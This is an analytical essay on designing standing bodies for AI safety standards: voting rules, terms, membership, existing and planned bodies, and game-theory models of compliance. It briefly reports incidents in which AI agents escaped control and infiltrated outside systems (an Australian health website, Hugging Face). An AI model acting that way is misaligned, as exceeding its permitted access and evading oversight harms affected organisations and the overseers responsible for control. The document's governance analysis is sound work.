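# Designing standing bodies that negotiate AI safety standards: seats, votes, terms and rotation

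## What a standing standards body is and what its founders must decide

An AI safety standard is a written rule for building, testing, releasing or monitoring AI systems that several organisations agree to apply in the same way. A standing body is an organisation that negotiates such standards repeatedly, with continuing membership and rules. Its members are likely to include frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest current capability), smaller developers, firms that deploy other companies' models, and government institutes that test models. Independent experts, who hold seats in their own right and take no pay from any company the standards cover, may sit beside them.

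Accountants, telecommunications engineers and trade ministries have run standing bodies for decades, but frontier AI is only starting to get them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Roberts and Ziosi (*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, 2025) find considerable ambiguity about what to standardise in advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. Founding a standing body settles who should do it, and its members can then continue to debate what to standardise and when.

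### Three kinds of standard

A safety standard might set a capability level that triggers safeguards. Under such a rule, if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, its developer must restrict access and protect the model against theft before releasing it. Developers already set levels like this for themselves in documents called safety frameworks, which *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares with formal standards. In a standing body, rivals would have to accept the same level and safeguards. They would also need a common vocabulary for what models can do, which is still being developed. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a draft out for ballot (ISO/IEC DIS 42102) that offers descriptors for AI methods and capabilities.

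A test procedure is a measurement standard that specifies which tasks the model is given, how many attempts it gets, what tools it may use and how testers score the results. Without a standard procedure, a capability level means little, because each developer can pick a test on which its own model scores below that level.

The third kind is a duty to report incidents. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate one for frontier developers. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to notify the government rapidly, but ministers have not yet given a starting date or said which companies and models the duty would cover. A government review of the infiltration of an Australian health website by OpenAI agents, published the same day, recommended considering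 fixed time limits and covering both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. A parliament can create the duty in one sentence, but somebody then has to specify whether a near miss counts and whether the time limit runs from when an engineer suspects an incident or from when the company confirms it.

### Not a conference, and not a regulator

Delegates to a standing body meet repeatedly, rather than once to negotiate a single text as they would at a conference. A company that loses on test procedures in the spring can therefore ask for something in return when reporting rules come up in the autumn. Unlike conference organisers, the founders of a standing body must choose its decision rules before anyone knows what will be proposed or which side they will be on.

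The Australian plan separates a regulator's power to compel and punish from technical work. A new regulator would enforce the obligations, with significant penalties, while the country's AI Safety Institute would supply expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has taken a similar advisory role. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by its staff, disclaims any wish to mandate requirements and offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards.

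Some people think voluntary standard-setting is the wrong starting point. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that government must ultimately set the standards and make them mandatory. This is a serious objection to a body made up only of developers, but a weaker one to a mixed body whose drafts a government may adopt, amend or reject. ARI itself wants developers' expertise to inform federal rules.

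In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage separates three things that governing frontier AI requires: standards, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. A standing body needs only members and a procedure to produce standards. The incentives may have to come from law or from customers, and the evidence from outside assessors. Appia, an effort described in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, is meant to help with the evidence. Its participants would turn standards into criteria that third parties can check. Founders who expect their body to provide all three need a charter that covers inspectors and sanctions as well as votes.

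### The parts of the body and the life of a standard

Most standing bodies have the same four parts. Members send delegates to speak or vote for them. A board, usually small, looks after the budget, the agenda and senior appointments. Working groups of specialists write the drafts. A permanent staff, the secretariat, prepares drafts, keeps records and serves all members.

A standard's path through ISO, whose members are national standards organisations, shows how these parts work together. ISO runs its AI work jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a committee called JTC 1. The committee's rule book, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), divides work on a standard into preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages.

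Someone first proposes a project, and the body decides whether to take it on. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that this step checks whether the work is necessary, for example whether it meets a market need. One frontier AI project is near this point now. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a risk-management framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

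A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it. A project can fail at any of these stages. Under the stage codes ISO uses to track projects, members can reject a proposal or return it to its submitter, the committee can send a draft back to the working group, and a project can be deleted at the preparatory or committee stage.

The next stage is the enquiry, a twelve-week vote with comments. ISO sends the draft to every national member and applies two tests. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Because the second test counts every vote, countries that took no part in the drafting can stop a text that the drafters like. Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, of whom 24 vote for the draft and 6 against. That passes the two-thirds test. If 20 other countries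 also vote, 8 of them against, then 14 of the 50 votes are negative, or 28 percent, and the draft goes back to the committee.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems, shows how long standard-setting can take. British readers could comment on the draft until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. The final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), followed on 22 September, and ISO (2023) published the first edition in December. The process took about eleven months from the end of public comment to publication, not counting the earlier drafting. That may be tolerable for a management standard, but a capability level could be out of date by then.

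Standards bodies also revise the standards they publish. ISO is already revising its test procedure for machine-learning classifiers (systems that sort items into categories), and the new draft adds regression, clustering and recommendation. A revision goes through drafting, comment and voting again, quite possibly with different people taking part.

### An example body with 15 votes

An invented body makes the founders' choices easier to work through. This example body has 15 votes:

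| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Leading developers | 3 |
| Other developers | 3 |
| Deploying firms | 2 |
| Government testing institutes | 3 |
| Independent experts | 4 |

In the table, developers and deployers together hold 8 of the 15 votes, so under simple majority rule the companies could pass anything they agreed on. A founder could choose this allocation without noticing that it gives companies this power.

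The founders first decide which groups get seats and how many votes each group has. They then decide how to admit new members, because the membership will change. If joining is easy and every new member gets a vote, a company can try packing, which means recruiting new voters to win a particular vote.

Once the founders have decided who votes, they choose a voting rule. The threshold is the number or share of votes needed to adopt a proposal. It also determines the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a proposal by opposing it. If adoption takes 12 of 15 votes, the blocking minority is four. Some bodies use rough consensus instead of counting votes. They adopt a proposal when the chair judges that members have answered the objections to it, even if some members still disagree.

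Members will sometimes fail to agree, so the charter needs a default standard, the rule that applies if the body adopts no new one. For example, the old standard might stay in force or lapse. The founder also sets the review period, the time between scheduled renegotiations of a standard.

Founders must also decide how long members serve. Terms can be staggered so that they end in different years and only part of the body changes at once. Rotation passes a seat or a vote from one member to another on a schedule, which lets several small developers share a single place. Decisions about records and staff come last, and a founder in a hurry may well skimp on them. But records and staff carry most of the institutional memory, which is what the body still knows about past decisions, reasons and failures after the people involved have left.

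### Why a founder cannot settle these one at a time

Suppose the example body has a threshold of 12. A proposal for a new capability level has exactly 12 supporters, and only the three leading developers oppose it, so it would pass if the members voted today. The opponents are one vote short of a blocking minority, but they delay the vote by 18 months by filing detailed comments and asking for another draft.

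Companies and institutes keep their votes when they change delegates, and this example assumes that they also keep their positions. When an independent expert leaves, the successor may vote differently. If the four experts serve staggered, non-renewable two-year terms, one seat changes hands every six months, and three of the four will have left before the vote. With six-year terms, one seat changes hands every 18 months, and only one expert will have left. For illustration, the example also assumes that each successor has a three-in-four chance of supporting the proposal, independently of the others.

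| Chance that the proposal passes after the delay | Two-year terms | Six-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 12 | 42% | 75% |
| Threshold of 10 | 98% | 100% |

At a threshold of 12 with two-year terms, all three successors must agree, and the chance of that is 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or about 42 percent. At a threshold of 10, the supporters can lose two votes and still win, so the proposal fails only if all three successors oppose it, a chance of 1 in 64. Short terms reduce the supporters' chance of winning by 33 percentage points under the higher threshold and by less than 2 under the lower one, so founders cannot judge whether two-year terms are a good idea without knowing the threshold.

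### Fitting the rules to the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that governments design institutions deliberately, to serve their own ends, and that institutions differ because they have different problems to solve. The paper compares institutions on five dimensions: membership, the scope of issues covered, the centralisation of tasks, control (mainly voting rules) and flexibility.

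They list four features of the problem. The first is the distribution problem, which is disagreement over which of several workable agreements to choose when each suits a different party. The second is the enforcement problem, which is the temptation to cheat on an agreement. They measure it by the lowest discount factor that would still support cooperation, where a discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period relative to the present one. The third is the number of parties and how unequal they are. The fourth is uncertainty about what others are doing, what they want and how the world works.

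From these pieces they build 16 conjectures, which they present as informal generalisations without formal derivations. Several apply directly to a charter. A strong temptation to cheat favours restricted membership, while a serious dispute over how to share the burden favours wider membership, because more parties make more trades possible. A body with both problems cannot solve both through membership, so Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different tool for each. For instance, it could restrict membership to deal with cheating and widen the range of issues it negotiates to deal with the dispute over burdens. The example body could negotiate capability levels and reporting duties as one package, so that a developer who gives way on one gains on the other.

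Parties who cannot foresee a rule's effects want both the power to block it and the ability to change it later, but every extra veto makes change harder. The Antarctic Treaty gave its parties a veto first and made change easier later. For the first thirty years, while they learned how the treaty worked, the parties could amend it only unanimously. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Thirty years is far too long for AI, but founders could similarly start with a high threshold for amendments and lower it after the first review.

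The paper says most of its framework extends beyond states, and companies fit it reasonably well. But its example of technical standards doesn't carry over to AI safety. The paper cites agreements on such standards as a case with no enforcement problem, because nobody gains by departing from them, which is true of a plug or a file format. A safety standard that delays a profitable release is closer to the paper's ozone example, where governments had to share the costs of cutting emissions and then make sure that everyone actually cut them.

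Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, accepts the project as a significant contribution but objects that it includes too little about interests and power. By his count, six of the eight case studies involve distribution problems, where earlier scholars expected the stronger party to get its way. He also points out that the definition covers only negotiated institutions, not those that the strong impose on the rest. The criticism is a little harsh, since one of the conjectures is that members who contribute more will get more control, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. But it matters when judging a charter. Suppose the example body's threshold were 13 instead of 12. Koremenos and colleagues could explain that as caution under uncertainty. It is also the lowest threshold at which the three leading developers can block a proposal by themselves, and they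 may have refused to join on any other terms.

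## The bodies that negotiate AI safety standards now, and those planned

None of the main AI bodies gives votes to all five groups in the example body. Companies mostly negotiate with other companies, and governments with other governments, while independent experts advise. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Body | Who sits | How it decides | Length of service | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
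| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | No published rule | No published term | Member companies |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards organisations | Consensus in committee, then national votes | Each country decides for its delegates | National organisations and experts' employers |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards organisations | As above, but larger countries' votes weigh more | As above | As above |
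| EU signatories' taskforce | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office chairs; voting rule unclear | While the company remains a signatory | Unclear |
| International network of AI institutes | Government institutes | Unclear | No fixed term | Governments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 individual experts | Assesses evidence, sets no standards | Three years | United Nations |
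| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly industry, in the original proposal |
| White House accord group | Six companies, meeting officials | No known rule | No known term | Unclear |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the nearest thing AI companies have to a standing body of their own. Its *Our mission* page describes a non-profit led by an executive director, Chris Meserole, with an operating board of representatives from the member companies. Member fees fund it. Governments and independent experts have no seats on the board, although outside specialists join some of the working groups.

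The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had jobs in policy or global affairs, so the board seems better suited to deciding what companies can accept than to settling how a test should work. One of the four, Michael Sellitto, was Anthropic's head of global affairs. Tino Cuéllar held that title by September 2026, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but it is unclear whether Anthropic also changed its representative on the Forum's board.

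Neither of the Forum's documents states how long board members serve or gives a voting rule, so an outsider can't tell whether one company can block a publication, or whether four can publish over the objections of two. This may not matter much for a body that mostly issues guidance, but it would matter a great deal if a government or a customer started treating the guidance as a requirement.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute. Under the 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, members must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company applying in December 2026 would therefore need a model that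 outperforms those already in wide use in December 2025. This admits developers who are up to about a year behind the best models on the market, and the Forum says it chose a broad definition on purpose.

The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies on its board had split the 2025 sum equally, each would have paid $500,000, very little for a company that trains frontier models. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that had run it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing.

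Some of the Forum's publications come close to safety standards. In March 2025 it proposed, as preliminary thinking, three levels of disclosure for biological test results, with some information made public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept private. In May it issued a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's annual report describes no procedure for turning a brief into a common rule, and no penalty for a member that ignores one.

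Members have gone further on sharing information. In March 2025 they signed an agreement covering flaws in models (such as ways of bypassing safeguards), threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Signing it took more commitment than publishing a brief. The agreement suggests that rivals can accept a duty to report when the information helps all of them defend themselves, though a rule that delayed one member's release would be harder to agree on.

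### National delegations at ISO and in Europe

SC 42, JTC 1's subcommittee for AI, has been working since 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. Its voting members are national standards organisations, so a developer has no vote of its own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can put experts on the American committee, but the United States casts only one vote. In the example body, the three leading developers hold three of the 15 votes and can oppose a proposal in their own names. In SC 42 they would first have to persuade the rest of the American committee, and then enough other countries.

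Large companies can get round this by taking part in several national committees, through their offices in different countries, and by having their experts write drafts in the working groups, where nobody counts votes. National organisations nominate these experts, who sit as individuals, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Charities and small developers have the same right to take part but much less money to do so. Experts stay for as long as somebody nominates and pays for them, so a company can keep the same expert on a subject for many years.

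Europe has a parallel committee, JTC 21, run by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Its work is more pressing because the European Commission asked it for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed.

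In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish, and allowed drafts that passed the enquiry vote to be published without a separate final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

Both measures save time by giving members fewer chances to influence a standard. A country that loses at the enquiry stage no longer gets a second vote after the drafters have dealt with the comments, and a small drafting group has more influence over the wording than a full committee would allow. This may well have been the right choice with a legal deadline already past, but CEN and CENELEC made it partway through the work, when members could already guess which drafts would benefit. A founder could write an emergency procedure into the charter before anyone knows whose proposal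 will need it.

### Bodies that governments run

The EU also has a body in which developers take part under their own names. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign may join a signatories' taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The taskforce discusses how to apply an existing text, so it is closer to a forum for interpretation than to a body whose members could vote for a different rule. The Commission keeps its power to enforce the Act.

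Government testing institutes have had their own network since November 2024. It started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom began coordinating it. Members run tests together and compare methods, which could produce the second kind of standard, the test procedure. Developers and China have no seats.

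Before the network first met, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three groupings through which the institutes could shape international standards: the countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 statement on AI safety; the United States and China, possibly with other signatories; and a grouping open to the whole world. The network, with its limited membership, resembles the first. The paper argued for involving the institutes because they combine technical expertise with government status and the ability to bring people together.

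That case looks weaker for the United States than it did in 2024. The American member is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reported that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that industry insiders also doubt the centre has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. Some of these insiders want an industry body to do more of the testing, so they have an interest in saying this. Still, a charter that reserves seats for government institutes has to allow for some being short of staff or changing heads every few months.

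Of these bodies, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the clearest rules on members' terms. The General Assembly appointed all 40 members together in February 2026, and they serve as individuals for three years. The panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and reached the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) reported that the panel called the escape "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans could lose control of AI. Governments are due to discuss such findings separately, first at an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December and then at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Standards organisations would still have to turn any shared principles into technical requirements.

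California's SB 813, in the form legislators first considered in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Such an organisation could have lasted for years and had its own board, but that version of the bill did not set up a single body in which developers and governments negotiate. Several certifiers could have operated at the same time with different standards.

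Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to outline his ideas later in December. On 4 December, King Charles launched voluntary principles with industry support at an evening reception at Buckingham Palace, attended by executives from six companies. The National reported that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, and the reception was closer to a conference than to a standing body.

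### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for a new industry body followed a summer in which the US government dealt with frontier models case by case. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Biometric Update, they stayed off for 18 days. During that time, Anthropic negotiated with officials who had no established procedure to follow.

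In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body instead, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry would fund the body and it would answer to the US government, much like FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules would cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

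Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats. On a 15-seat board, at least eight members would be independent. The example body has only four, so on paper Hassabis's board would be much further from the companies' control. His outline leaves open who would appoint the independent members, and their majority would protect much less against company control if the companies chose them.

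He also expected the body to need substantial money, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate staff and pay for computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him on this. It also quotes the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel". The Frontier Model Forum's $3 million a year would cover little large-scale testing, so the companies would have to pay far more.

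The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American news site The Information. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly objected. Stan says it stalled because the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

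The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most public information about the planned body comes from that report, which relied on unnamed sources.

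The authority's planned work covers two of the three kinds of standard. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. Some members want it to add to CAISI's tests, 李 reports, but nobody has decided how the two would divide the work. Stan notes that the plan sets out no enforcement powers.

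The companies seem to have thought more about who would lead the authority than about who would vote in it. People under discussion for the senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not formally contacted everybody on the list. Christiano has technical standing and a government role, but he also helps to oversee one of the companies that the standards would cover, so a charter needs to define independence.

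Membership remained undecided. The working group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover their models later if they reached a capability level chosen by the authority. The founding companies could therefore decide which of their competitors' models counted as frontier before those competitors had any say. The authority could not make outsiders comply without a law behind it, but customers or a later government might adopt its list of frontier models.

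Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. A body without Meta could still set useful standards for its members. But if safeguards delay a release, the companies that accept them will be competing with a large rival that has not.

In early October a news aggregator reported that the authority had formally launched, but this remains unconfirmed. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more of his time on policy.

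### The White House accord

Meta did sign a looser, voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about 10 people might watch over it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

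All four promises concern what happens inside each company. A further sentence could lead to negotiation, since it commits the companies to meet in order to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That sentence is the only part of the accord that resembles the founding of a standing body, and it leaves out everything a charter would have to settle.

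The six companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

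An auditor hired on the last permitted day will have 31 days before the company's board committee meets, so the first reviews can hardly be thorough. The word "internal" also suggests that each company may write its own minimum standards. Six companies could then all meet the January date with different rules, and one could lack a safeguard that another considers a minimum.

Neither the accord nor the White House's account of the December meeting, as the press has reported them, contains a rule for voting or for admitting new members; companies opt in. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this flexibility and companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, but criticizes the accord for leaving the government's role unclear. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the accord by acting against a company that breaks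 a public promise. That would give the accord some force, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as it can.

The three industry groups have overlapping memberships:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum board, late 2025 | Planning the Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | No | No |
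| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |

Meta opposes a body with authority over its products, which is consistent with its having accepted a forum that issues guidance and an accord that leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in all three groups. If they launch the authority on their own, they can agree on a charter quickly. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX would then have to decide whether to join under rules that their competitors wrote.

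## Checking whether competing developers would keep to an agreed standard

A company that signs a common safety standard can still gain by quietly ignoring it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on problems from game theory, includes a scenario in which two fictional companies negotiate a joint standard against misuse of their models. If both enforce it, each loses some lucrative but risky customers, and misuse falls sharply. If only one enforces it, the other gains those customers and still benefits from its rival's stricter checks. The company that enforces the standard alone does worst, with higher costs and less business.

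Two companies that agree to a safety standard face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. If they faced this choice only once, they would have no reason to comply. Members of a standing body face it again in every review period, so a company that cheats now may suffer for it later.

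### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers receive these payoffs in each review period:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cheats | 5 | 1 |

Each developer complies until it learns that the other has cheated, and after that it never complies again. Write δ for the discount factor, the value a developer puts on the next period relative to this one. A developer that always complies earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats earns 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying pays at least as well if

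3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In other words, a developer complies if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. (Patience has a cost too, since parties with long horizons may hold out longer before they agree on a standard at all.)

Even two patient developers may fail to comply. If each expects the other to cheat in every period, neither gains by complying. A discount factor above 0.5 makes compliance possible, but each developer still needs a reason to expect the other to comply.

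### Slow detection and the chance of a decisive lead

So far, the cheat has gained for only one period before its rival found out. If discovery takes L periods, the cheat earns 5 in each of them and 1 in each period afterwards. Multiplied by 1 − δ as before, its total is 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L. This is at most 3 only if δ^L is at least 0.5.

Suppose also that in each period there is a chance p that one developer gains a decisive lead and the race ends, after which nobody can reward or punish anyone. A future period then matters only if the race lasts that long, so δ(1 − p) replaces δ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a lag of two periods, compliance requires 0.9(1 − p) to be at least 0.71, so it fails once p exceeds about 21 percent.

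| Periods before discovery | Minimum discount factor | Highest chance of a decisive lead per period that still allows compliance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 7% |

A limit of 21 percent is fairly low. If the review period is a year, a company that expected a 50 percent chance of a decisive lead within two years would put the yearly chance at about 29 percent. It would comply only if its rivals could discover cheating within about 18 months.

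These figures also assume, optimistically, that cheating doesn't help a developer take the lead. Suppose each developer normally has an even chance of getting ahead, and undiscovered cheating raises the cheater's chance to three in four. With a two-period lag and a 10 percent chance per period that the race ends, cheating is worthwhile if winning is worth more than about 81, the value of 27 periods of compliance. If the chance of the race ending is 20 percent, a value of 3.4 is enough, barely more than one period of compliance. A developer could therefore ignore the value of winning while the race looked long, but find that it outweighed everything else a year or two later.

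### What a standing body can change

Shortening the detection lag is the most valuable thing a body can do in this model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law requiring the largest developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to report serious security incidents within 15 days. If cheating were detected within half a year, the same developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would comply even with a 72 percent yearly chance of a decisive lead.

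A company that is cheating on the standard still writes its own risk report. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, should be harder to mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them, but thezvi reports that companies have so far given them less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that is trying to hide a violation could therefore go undetected for much longer than the official reporting interval.

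Auditors who test only released models also begin their checks late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival AI firms, each of which sees the other's new capabilities only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A standard that covers internal use therefore needs auditors who can examine models before release.

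A standing body can also reduce the work of checking. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), direct cooperation between rivals isn't worthwhile, because they have to find each other, settle how to share intellectual property, draft a contract without giving away secrets, and build a system for checking on each other. Six companies form 15 pairs, so checking in pairs would take 15 such systems, while a single body would need six relationships. For a body that also pools research, the paper warns that the expected damage rises if cooperation speeds up development and no fee makes the companies pay for the added risk.

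A shared record of the results of compliance checks can show every member who has complied. Each member can then act on how a company has treated others, and newcomers can look up a company's history before relying on that company.

With a record of who cheated, members can penalize that company alone by fining it, suspending its vote or publishing the finding. In the two-developer model, the only punishment is to abandon the standard. In a body of six companies, that would also hurt the five that had done nothing wrong. It would be reckless if auditors make mistakes, because a single false accusation would end cooperation for good. If auditors wrongly accuse a compliant developer 5 percent of the time in each period, the chance of at least one false accusation between two compliant developers over ten periods is 64 percent.

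FINRA, the model for the body that Demis Hassabis proposed, has enforcement powers, but its critics say it uses them too gently. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy thought at least 13 deserved the label. Brokerages fund FINRA, much as AI companies would provide most of the funding for the planned Standards Authority.

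### When members would rather forgive

Regular meetings make it easier to agree on a standard, but also to forgive a member that breaks it. Once cooperation has collapsed, each developer earns 1 per period instead of 3, so at the next meeting both would gain by starting again, whoever was to blame. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no chance of the race ending, the extra 2 per period is worth 20 to each of them. A developer that expects cooperation to restart therefore has little reason to fear being caught breaking the standard.

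*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, 1989) defines an agreement as weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a point at which all parties would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. An agreement enforced by the threat to abandon the standard for good fails this test, because after a breakdown both developers would rather go back to complying.

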